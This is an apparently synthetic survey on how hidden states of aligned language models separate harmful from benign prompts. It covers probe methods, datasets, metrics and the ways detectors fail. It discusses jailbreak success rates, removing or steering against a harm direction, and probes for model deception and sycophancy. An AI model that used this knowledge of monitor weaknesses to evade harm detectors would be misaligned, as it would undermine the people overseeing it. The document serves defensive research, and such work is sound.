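# Separating harmful from benign prompts in the hidden representations of aligned language models

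## Hidden states, aligned models and the two kinds of prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word is. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. In many models, these numbers differ between harmful requests, such as a question about disposing of evidence after a crime, and benign ones, such as a question about disposing of recycling. Researchers call this difference separation. Since 2023 they have measured it in many models and used it to detect harmful requests and to make models better at refusing them.

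### From tokens to hidden states

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, and the token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state there. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a twenty-token prompt produces 640 hidden states.

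A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update for a single token as

h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

where h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on one token at a time. The formula hides an order of operations that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) spells out: the layer adds the attention output first, and the MLP then works on that sum. Since every step is an addition, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

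After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities (*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). At the end of a user's prompt, these probabilities determine whether the reply starts with something like "Sure" or "Sorry".

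In these models, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The prompts "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" therefore have identical hidden states at every layer up to and including the word "a". Only the last token can draw on the whole prompt, which is why Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, used its hidden state to summarise the prompt. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, add the practical reason that using one position per prompt makes prompts of different lengths comparable. Both arguments are based on the network's design, and they show that the last token can summarise the prompt but not that it keeps everything of interest.

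Chat software wraps each user message in a template, with fixed markers for where the message ends and the reply begins, so the last token is usually the same marker for every prompt. Any difference between two prompts' hidden states at that position therefore comes from earlier tokens, through attention.

Some researchers pool hidden states by averaging them over several tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages over the template tokens after the user's message in one analysis, and over the model's entire written-out reasoning in another. Averaging over a whole prompt would include early tokens that came before anything harmful, which is one reason to use tokens near the end. Most recent work does this. For example, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) still takes the last token, but at every layer.

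### Aligned models, refusal and its failures

A base model is pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, harmful or not. An aligned model is trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, typically with reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization, which both train a model towards answers that people prefer.

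Models called "aligned" vary widely in how often they comply with harmful questions. When Zheng and colleagues put 100 harmful questions to eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-chat complied with none of them and the first version of Mistral-instruct complied with 65.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal as two steps, identifying a request as harmful and then declining to carry it out. Either step can fail without the other. Declining too readily is called over-refusal, and it shows up on borderline prompts, which are benign but worded like harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of 250 such prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt,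 full refusals fell to 14%, so a good part of the over-refusal came from those instructions and not from the model's weights.

The opposite failure is compliance with a harmful request, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to cause it. Researchers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the harmful answer. These rates are hard to compare between papers. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens the model may generate before scoring could shift the rate by up to 30%, and they fixed the number at 512.

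### The prompt sets

A handful of public collections recur throughout this research.

- AdvBench is a set of 500 harmful instructions that Andy Zou and other researchers released in 2023.
- HarmBench holds 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, from cybercrime to harassment; 400 are text only and 110 come with an image.
- BeaverTails, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, built from deliberately provocative questions, has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs on 16,851 prompts.
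- XSTest sets its 250 borderline prompts against 200 unsafe ones that differ by a minimal edit, such as "kill a person" for "kill a Python process".
- Alpaca is a benign set: Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) describes 52,000 demonstrations of instruction-following, which an OpenAI model generated.
- Dolly, also benign, consists of 15,000 requests and responses that employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand, according to Willison, in *Free Dolly*.

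BeaverTails assigns safety labels to question-answer pairs, so a harmful question with a responsible answer is labeled safe. About 45% of all pairs are labeled safe. Researchers who use the questions alone as "harmful prompts" are therefore relying on where the questions came from, not on the label.

A larger worry is that the harmful and benign sets differ in author, style and subject, so a classifier that tells AdvBench from Alpaca may be relying on any of these differences. The harmful sets are also not fully independent of each other. Mazeika and colleagues modelled 200 of the HarmBench behaviours on AdvBench and a similar dataset. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 from 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones. Of the 144, very few contained natural conversations between users and models,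 and 113 were in English only. A new test set may therefore be closely related to the training set and look little like what real users type.

### How researchers noticed the separation

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) asked whether jailbreaks work by making harmful requests look benign inside the model. They ran 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, through Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They paired each harmful instruction with a benign one and took the difference between their hidden states. To extract a harm direction, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to these differences. Scoring new instructions along this direction distinguished harmful from benign ones with over 90% accuracy.

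The accuracy stayed above 90% when jailbreaks were added. One of the two jailbreaks got past Vicuna's refusals about half the time, and the other nearly always did, so they had not worked by erasing the difference between the two kinds of prompt. But the test covered only one model and a small sample, and AdvBench commands differ from ShareGPT requests in many ways besides harm.

Zheng and colleagues addressed that objection by having ChatGPT write 100 pairs of harmful and benign questions. Both questions in a pair used the same verb in the same "How to" form, and the average lengths were kept almost equal, at 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. In the eight chat models they tested, the harmful and benign questions still fell largely on opposite sides of a simple boundary.

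The main subject was safety prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to behave responsibly. Even without a safety prompt, harmful and benign questions were already separated, both in models that refused and in models that mostly did not. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably increase the separation, which suggests that such prompts do not work by helping the model tell the two kinds of question apart. Instead, both kinds shifted in similar directions, towards the region where refusals are common. With the standard Llama 2 safety prompt, Orca-2's compliance with harmful questions fell from 54% to 2%, while Llama-2-chat's refusals of benign questions rose from 4% to 21%.

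Zhou and colleagues asked where the separation between harmful and benign prompts comes from. They trained two simple classifiers on the last token's hidden state at each layer, in base and aligned versions of five model families. On the embeddings, the classifiers did little better than guessing, as expected, because the last token contains no information about the rest of the prompt before the first attention step. A few layers later, they passed 95% accuracy, and did about as well on the base models as on the aligned ones. On this evidence, pretraining alone is enough to separate the two kinds of prompt. However, the harmful prompts came from existing benchmarks and the benign ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the classifiers may have been able to use differences in style, which the matched pairs of Zheng and colleagues would have removed.

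According to Zhou and colleagues, the effect of alignment appears further up, in the middle layers. They converted the hidden states there into the tokens the network would produce if it stopped at that layer. In aligned models, harmful prompts led to words with a negative tone and benign prompts to words with a positive one; base models showed no such pattern. Models whose middle layers gave more uniform words across harmful prompts also tended to have lower attack success rates, with a correlation of −0.516 for plain harmful prompts and −0.810 for jailbreaks. Both correlations are based on seven models, and the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

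Results from Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, seem at first to contradict the finding about base models. On the matched questions from Zheng and colleagues, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models clearly separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but Gemma-7B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, did not. Lin, He and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's lack of explicit safety alignment. The difference between the two groups made up 8% of the variation in Gemma's hidden states and at least 43% in those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (two principal components held 50.43% of the variation, and 85.57% of that lay between the groups).

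But a classifier can separate the two groups if they barely overlap in some direction, even if the difference between them is small compared with everything else that varies. Eight per cent of the variation could be ample for that. How separated the groups appear therefore depends a good deal on the measure, and a model might score well on Zhou and colleagues' test and badly on the one Lin and colleagues used.

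Later studies have mostly broadened the evidence. *Skin-Deep* (2026) fitted directions on some of its prompts and found that they separated the rest in all fourteen models tested this way. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, studied eleven models on scientific topics and found that different kinds of content become more separated in deeper layers.

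### Reading the separation and enlarging it

Zou and colleagues divided their field into reading hidden states and controlling them, and work on harmful prompts has split along similar lines.

Reading a model's hidden states doesn't change the model. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, scores each incoming prompt, and the system blocks or flags high-scoring ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector works this way, as does the guardrail that Saglam and colleagues built on final-layer hidden states. This approach is attractive because the model already computes the hidden states, so the probe adds little computation.

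Researchers enlarge the separation to change what the model does. In an early example, Zheng and colleagues replaced the words of a safety prompt with trainable vectors. They froze the model's weights and adjusted the vectors until harmful questions moved towards the refusal region and benign ones moved away from it. When they started from the Llama 2 safety prompt, compliance with AdvBench requests fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. Later methods retrain the model itself.

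Either use can fail without the other. A probe's poor performance is little evidence of how the model will answer, and a model whose hidden states are clearly separated may still comply with harmful prompts, as Vicuna did under jailbreaks.

They do share a weakness. Probes and models are both trained on harmful prompts that have already been collected, but the ones that matter after release will be different. Testing on a held-out part of the same collection, as *Skin-Deep* did, checks for this only weakly. A harder test uses out-of-distribution prompts, which come from a source, topic, style or format absent from the training data.

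Early evidence conflicts on whether better separation carries over to unfamiliar prompts. Zheng and colleagues' safety prompt was not trained on AdvBench but still reduced compliance there, although its training targeted refusal as well as separation. Wang and colleagues found that probes with nearly perfect scores on familiar datasets missed most of the harmful prompts in unfamiliar ones. It is still unclear whether improving separation on known prompts, especially in the intermediate layers, also improves it on unknown prompts, and whether the model then refuses the harmful ones.

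## How a probe reads harmfulness from a hidden state

A probe takes a hidden state and returns a score, which should be higher for harmful prompts than for benign ones. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B this takes only 4,096 multiplications per prompt, but choosing the weights and interpreting the score are hard.

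### From labelled prompts to a tested probe

Tsatsos (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos ran each of the 450 labelled XSTest prompts through the model once and, at every layer, averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens to get one vector per prompt and layer. Tsatsos then standardised the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, which keeps a coordinate from dominating just because its values are large. Finally, Tsatsos fitted a classifier to the vectors from a single layer.

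Only prompts outside the training set can test such a classifier. With 4,096 weights and 450 prompts, a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Since XSTest's unsafe prompts are close variants of its safe ones, a random split would put close variants of most test prompts into the training set. Tsatsos instead sorted the prompts into eight groups that each share a set of alarming words, trained on seven groups, tested on the eighth, and repeated this for every group. Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the seven training groups, since picking the layer that does best on the test prompts would inflate the result.

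The last step is choosing the threshold. Tsatsos kept the classifier's default, the score at which it assigns equal probability to "unsafe" and "safe". That default makes sense if harmful prompts are about as common in use as in training and a missed harmful prompt is as bad as a false alarm, but neither is true for a public chatbot. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold on separate validation prompts by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the largest weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

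They also tried two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score above the upper threshold count as attacks, prompts below the lower one pass, and a larger language model classifies the rest. Combining the probe with the language model produced fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

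### Finding the direction

The simplest linear probe needs no optimisation. Let μ₁ be the average hidden state of the harmful training prompts and μ₀ that of the benign ones. The harm direction is the difference of class means,

w = μ₁ − μ₀

and the score of a new hidden state h is the dot product w · h. A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the means, w · (μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with harmful prompts at (2, 1) and (3, 2) and benign ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The means are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and their difference is w = (2, 1). The point halfway between the means is (1.5, 1), and its score, 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, is the threshold. The harmful prompts score 5 and 8 and the benign ones 1 and 2, so the probe classifies all four correctly. A new prompt at (2, 0.5) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, which is above the threshold, so the probe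 flags it as harmful.

This method ignores how much the prompts of one kind vary among themselves. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for that:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. It measures how widely each coordinate varies among prompts of the same kind and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of noisy coordinates. In the example, the two coordinates are equally noisy and uncorrelated once both classes are pooled, so LDA gives the same direction. If the first coordinate had four times the variance of the second, the direction would become (0.5, 1). The new prompt would then score 1.5, below the halfway point of 1.75, and would pass. LDA is harder to apply to real hidden states because a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has over 8 million distinct entries, too many to determine from a few hundred prompts.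 In practice, LDA needs a simplifying assumption about Σ.

Logistic regression fits the boundary directly. It turns the score into a probability of harm,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and searches for the w and b that minimise a total penalty. Each harmful prompt adds −log p(h) to the penalty and each benign prompt adds −log(1 − p(h)), so confident mistakes are the most expensive. A further term, λ‖w‖², keeps the weights small. It is needed because, whenever a boundary separates the training prompts perfectly, doubling all the weights lowers the rest of the penalty, and the weights would grow forever. Every prompt counts equally towards a class mean, whereas logistic regression depends most on prompts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

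A support vector machine (SVM) trains w and b with the hinge loss. With y = 1 for harmful prompts and y = −1 for benign ones, each prompt adds max(0, 1 − y(w · h + b)) to the loss, which is zero for any prompt far enough on the correct side. If the classes are separable, the SVM finds the boundary with the largest margin, the distance to the nearest training examples. For the four points above, that boundary has the direction (1, 1) and the threshold 2. Its margin is 0.71, compared with 0.45 for the difference of means. The new prompt scores 2.5, which is still over the threshold.

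### Boundaries that bend

Each of these probes draws one flat boundary, which fails if harmful prompts lie on several sides of the benign ones. One remedy is to use several boundaries. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a set of 16 hinge-loss probes at one layer, trained on the tokens of model answers. Benign tokens must stay on the correct side of all 16 boundaries, while a harmful token only has to cross one, so the set can detect harms that lie in different directions.

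The other remedy is a small neural network, or MLP. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and repeats this before computing the final score. Its boundary can curve, but it has many more weights to fit. The result also depends on the random numbers that training starts from. Kramár and colleagues found that results varied enough to make use of, so they trained many copies and kept those that did best on validation data.

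In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe, a six-layer MLP with 12.6 million parameters, on the last token's hidden state at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags). F1 was 99.1% on plain prompts from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection, 82.7% on BeaverTails, and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, a set of labelled conversations with language models. They left out the jailbreak half of WildJailbreak, so the 99.1% does not cover jailbreaks.

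Khatri and colleagues compared these results with published scores of guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. On AEGIS 2.0 the probe scored 83.5%, ahead of the 81.9% scored by WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. On BeaverTails it scored below WildGuard (84.4%) and well below BeaverDam (89.9%). Coming this close to much larger models is impressive for a probe that runs in under a millisecond, but it had the advantage of being trained on data from the same collections as its tests, and the BeaverTails labels describe answers, not prompts. The experiment can't establish the paper's conclusion that safety information is linearly separable in hidden states, because the probe is an MLP, which doesn't need linear separability, and the paper reports no linear probe for comparison.

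### Choices that change the result

Two probes with the same formula can perform quite differently depending on which tokens they read, though the difference was small in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026). The study scored whole exchanges, prompt and answer together, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one. Averaging over tokens gave 0.982, and using only the last token gave 0.972.

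Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found larger differences between averaging over tokens and using only the last token on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For detecting high-stakes conversations, such as a discussion of a failing dam, averaging scored 0.774 on unfamiliar data and the last token scored 0.687. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, the last token did best, at 0.879. The sycophantic and candid replies in that dataset followed a template and differed mostly in their final words, so averaging diluted the difference. Averaging worked better for detecting high stakes because the stakes depended on the whole conversation.

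Averaging over tokens is a problem for long inputs because a harmful request in a long document contributes little to the mean. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that takes the maximum over tokens. It worked better than averaging on long inputs, even though they trained it only on short ones.

The choice of layer seems to matter less, at least within a certain range. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tsatsos's selection rule picked layers from 12 to 23 depending on the training prompts, which suggests that many layers in that range work about equally well. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* reports similar performance across the later layers and finds that the last token's final hidden state is enough for a good detector. Other probes combine several layers.

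A probe trained to tell harmful content from benign content may learn to recognise topics such as weapons. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, tries to avoid this by labelling prompts according to what the model did. Its positive examples are harmful prompts that the model refused, and its negative examples are safe prompts that it answered. But the positive examples are still all harmful and the negative ones all safe, so a probe that only recognises such topics could do just as well as before. The procedure discards harmful prompts that the model answered and safe prompts that it refused, which are the examples that could separate the effect of content from that of behaviour.

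### One harm direction or many

Using a single label also assumes that fraud, racism and bomb-making have something in common inside the model. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline et al., 2025) tested this by training a separate linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm, using ten harmful questions and ten benign Alpaca prompts per category. The probes read the output of the attention step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which worked slightly better than the full hidden state. Mean accuracy on held-out data was 90%, although only two of the twenty prompts in each category were held out.

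Shah and colleagues stacked the weight vectors of each layer's 55 probes into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that the vectors have most in common, then the next, and so on. At every layer but the second-to-last, the first direction alone accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length. If the vectors were equally long, a typical probe at those layers would be within about 13 degrees of the shared direction. That is very close for a space of thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

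However, the 55 probes may not have harmfulness in common. They all contrasted questions from one harmful dataset with Alpaca prompts, so any difference in style between the two sources would push every probe the same way. When Shah and colleagues looked for the words that triggered the probes most in other text, the weapons probe at layer 16 responded most to "Talal", "the" and "Halifax". Nine of its top ten words were also in the top ten for the data-theft probe at layer 19. The combined probes, which flagged a prompt if any of the 55 did, averaged only 65% accuracy on HarmBench requests and school mathematics problems, where guessing gives 50%.

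A further experiment complicates the idea of a single direction. For each category, Shah and colleagues removed the probe's direction w from every hidden state x,

x′ = x − ((x · w) / (w · w)) w

and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were again highly accurate, and their directions also had most of their length in common. So the hidden states contain at least one more direction that separates these prompts. This is less surprising than it may sound. Removing the difference of class means makes the two averages identical, but a trained probe usually finds a somewhat different direction, and removing that one leaves part of the difference between the averages behind for the next probe to find.

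Other evidence suggests that some harms fit a common direction badly. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured how consistently scores along an LDA direction rose from layer to layer. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, direct harmful requests scored 0.79 on this index and social stereotypes 0.58, not far above the benign average of 0.49. Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that harms which depend on cultural context need more than one direction. *HarmThoughts* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of harmful behaviour in the written-out reasoning of four models. This doesn't directly contradict Shah and colleagues, because reasoning steps differ from prompts. A low-dimensional subspace, with one dominant direction and a few others for particular harms, would fit all three results. However, none of these studies removed the differences between datasets well enough to establish how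 many directions are needed.

### Single neurons as detectors

All the probes described so far need labelled prompts and can pick up accidental patterns in them. One way to avoid this is to use parts of the model that already respond to harmful text. The MLP in each layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the hidden state. The activation can serve as a score without any training if we know which neuron to read.

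Labeled examples make it easy to find neurons that track a property such as harmfulness. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited linear probes to a chosen number of neurons. Setting that number to one identifies the single neuron that best predicts the property. *NeST* (2026) trains a probe on harmful and benign prompts to select a small set of safety neurons, then fine-tunes them.

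Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, detected harmful text using neurons chosen without labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automatically written descriptions of them, and what they add to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful for kinds of harm for which nobody has collected examples yet.

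An old objection is that single neurons respond to unrelated things. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the hidden state at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In one of their examples, a neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one clear meaning, which helps in understanding the model, but it would be a poor detector of hacking requests because it would also activate on questions about the Bible. The old objection still has some force for detectors, since they depend on what activates a neuron.

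### What a successful probe proves

If a probe works on held-out prompts, the label can be decoded from the hidden state. This result is limited because the model computes the hidden state from the prompt, so the state cannot contain anything about the prompt that was not already in the text. The model may, however, have put that information into a form that a simple classifier can read.

To check how much the model contributes, researchers compare the probe with a text-only baseline. This is a classifier trained on the words or letters of the same prompts, without the model. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, although their advantage shrank on unfamiliar prompts. More capable text classifiers can outperform probes. In tests by Guan and colleagues, two language models trained or fine-tuned for moderation reached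 0.995 and 0.996 from the text alone, ahead of every probe, though the probes needed less compute.

Control tasks check whether a probe's accuracy could come from the probe memorising labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in 2019 for probes that read grammar. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and compared its accuracy with that on the real task. If the two are close, the real result is weak evidence about the model. For whole prompts, the nearest equivalent is to shuffle the labels and retrain. Accuracy on held-out prompts should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the training and test sets probably overlap.

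Tsatsos found that distilling a base model, here by fine-tuning it on reasoning written by a stronger model, rotated its harm direction by 30 to 35 degrees. As controls, Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These rotated by similar amounts, so the harm direction's rotation is not evidence that distillation affected safety in particular.

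Neither check shows that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the output changes. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* uses its probe only to screen candidates, then tests each one by activation patching, which replaces a component's activation during a run with its value from another run. Another method is steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states as the model runs.

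Bajwa and Poesio compared how well the same directions detect a behavior and steer the model. For deception, logistic regression gave the best detector on unfamiliar data. They then added each direction to honest transcripts and asked the model whether the assistant had been deceptive. At the highest strength, the difference-of-means direction moved the model's answers by 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, while the logistic regression direction moved them by only 0.13 times that gap. A direction can therefore be good for detection and have almost no effect on the model's answers. The ranking of the methods changed for sycophancy, so there is no general rule about which probe steers best.

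Shah and colleagues tested their dominant harm direction by steering against it and by removing it. Steering against it cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%, so the direction can affect behaviour. Removing it barely changed the share of safe answers to 100 harmful requests, which went from 89% to 91%. If the model relied on this direction to recognise what it should refuse, removing it should have made the answers less safe. Either the model recognises harmful requests in some other way, or it can keep refusing by using the other directions that Shah and colleagues found with their second set of probes.

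## How the quality of the separation is measured

Some measures of separation count the mistakes a probe makes at a particular threshold, and some depend only on how the probe ranks the prompts. Others use no probe and compute distances between the hidden states of harmful and benign prompts. Papers often report only one or two of these measures, so it helps to know what each misses.

To compare these measures, suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 for benign prompts and mean 4 for harmful prompts, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The threshold is 2, halfway between the means.

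### Accuracy, AUROC and detection rate

Accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe classifies correctly:

accuracy = (harmful prompts flagged + benign prompts passed) / all prompts

In the example, 97.7% of each kind of prompt fall on the correct side of the threshold, so the probe's accuracy is 97.7%. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is more accurate, at 99.9%, though far less useful. At that rate, only about 4% of the prompts the probe flags are harmful, because the 2.3% of benign prompts that exceed the threshold far outnumber the harmful ones. Neither problem shows up on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts.

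AUROC depends neither on the threshold nor on how common harmful prompts are. With n₁ harmful prompts scoring sᵢ and n₀ benign prompts scoring tⱼ, it is

AUROC = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ [sᵢ > tⱼ]

where the bracket is 1 if the harmful prompt scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example it is 0.998.

The measured quality of the separation depends on which benign prompts the researchers chose. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five detectors scored 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad contrast between harmful and benign prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 when the benign prompts closely matched the harmful ones. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports a similar result for one collection, JailbreakBench, whose benign prompts touch on sensitive themes such as drug use in fiction. On the features used in that paper, AdvBench's harmful prompts overlapped much more with these benign prompts than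 with routine requests to an assistant.

An untrained model can also produce a high AUROC. Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. They used BeaverTails questions as harmful prompts and Alpaca as benign ones, and AUROC was very high almost from the start of training. This is possible because the two datasets use different words, and even a network with random weights carries traces of the input words into its hidden states. When a language model reworded the test prompts, some early values fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The untrained network came close to chance only on test sets whose benign prompts had the same sentence structure as the harmful ones but innocent content.

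A detector in use has a single threshold, usually one that flags very few benign prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, therefore recommend measuring the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They score a set C of benign calibration prompts and choose the threshold τ so that a share α of them lies above it:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

Here s(x) is the score of prompt x, and Q₁₋α is the value at or below which a share 1 − α of the scores fall. The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that score above τ. Tehabsim and colleagues set α to 5% to compare with earlier work and to 1% as a stricter level for deployment. In the example, an α of 1% gives a threshold τ of 2.33 and a detection rate of 95.3%.

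AUROC can be high even when the detection rate is low, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all benign prompts. If every prompt from one family of jailbreaks scores higher than exactly 95% of benign prompts, the AUROC for that family is 0.95, but a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts detects none of those jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues found families with a high AUROC and a low detection rate, and they recommend reporting each family separately.

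This measure is noisy. For one of their settings, Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on 200 Dolly prompts. At that size, a 1% threshold depends on the two or three highest scores, and another sample of 200 could move it considerably. One way to reduce the noise is to assume a shape for the distribution of scores. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) sets its threshold two standard deviations above the mean benign score, which should spare about 97.5% of benign prompts. That figure holds only if the scores are roughly normally distributed. In the worst case, 20% of benign prompts could lie that far above the mean.

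### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Suppose a change, such as a model update or an unfamiliar style of prompt, shifts the hidden states so that every score in the example falls by 3. Benign scores now have mean −3 and harmful ones mean 1. Each harmful prompt still scores higher than the same benign prompts as before, so AUROC stays at 0.998. But the threshold is still 2, so only 15.9% of harmful prompts exceed it, down from 97.7%. If every score had risen by 3 instead, the probe would catch nearly all harmful prompts but also flag 84.1% of benign ones.

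Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that real updates can have this effect. They kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the model underneath. Across 18 comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The mean and standard deviation of the benign scores explained most of the changes, so rescoring stored benign prompts is a good check that needs no new labels.

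The failure here is one of what researchers call threshold transfer, where a cut-off chosen in one setting gives the same error rates in another. Changing the prompts can also cause this failure. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that the ranking can hold after such a change even when threshold transfer fails. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), thresholds set on plain harmless prompts flagged roughly a third of reworded harmless prompts.

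### Distances between the two groups

The simplest measure that needs no probe is the distance between the class means μ₁ and μ₀, also called centroids:

‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The distance between the two centroids doesn't account for how spread out each class is. A distance of 4 is large if prompts in the same class typically differ by 1, but small if they differ by 20. Maruyama and Pace found that the prompts in both classes moved much closer to their centroids during pretraining, so the same distance means more separation late in pretraining than early on.

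*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) reports the Euclidean distance at each layer together with a measure of overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap at all.

The cosine between the centroids compares their directions and leaves out their lengths:

cos(μ₁, μ₀) = (μ₁ · μ₀) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₀‖)

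The cosine similarity between the harmful and benign centroids is a poor measure of separation, because hidden states often share a large component that dominates the result. Suppose the centroids are (100, 2) and (100, −2) and each group has a spread of 0.5 along the second coordinate. The groups barely overlap, yet the cosine is 0.9992. Subtracting the overall mean first doesn't help. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the centroids then point in exactly opposite directions, and the cosine is −1 however badly the groups are mixed.

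A more informative choice is the cosine between a single prompt's hidden state and the harm direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt compute it at every layer l:

p(l) = (h(l) · v(l)) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖v(l)‖)

where v(l) is that layer's harm direction. Long hidden states get no advantage from this score, which always lies between −1 and 1. A value of 0.4 may look modest, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in either direction. To measure separation, one still has to compare the scores of the two groups.

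The Fisher ratio makes that comparison by dividing the squared difference between the mean scores by the sum of the variances:

J = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (σ₁² + σ₀²)

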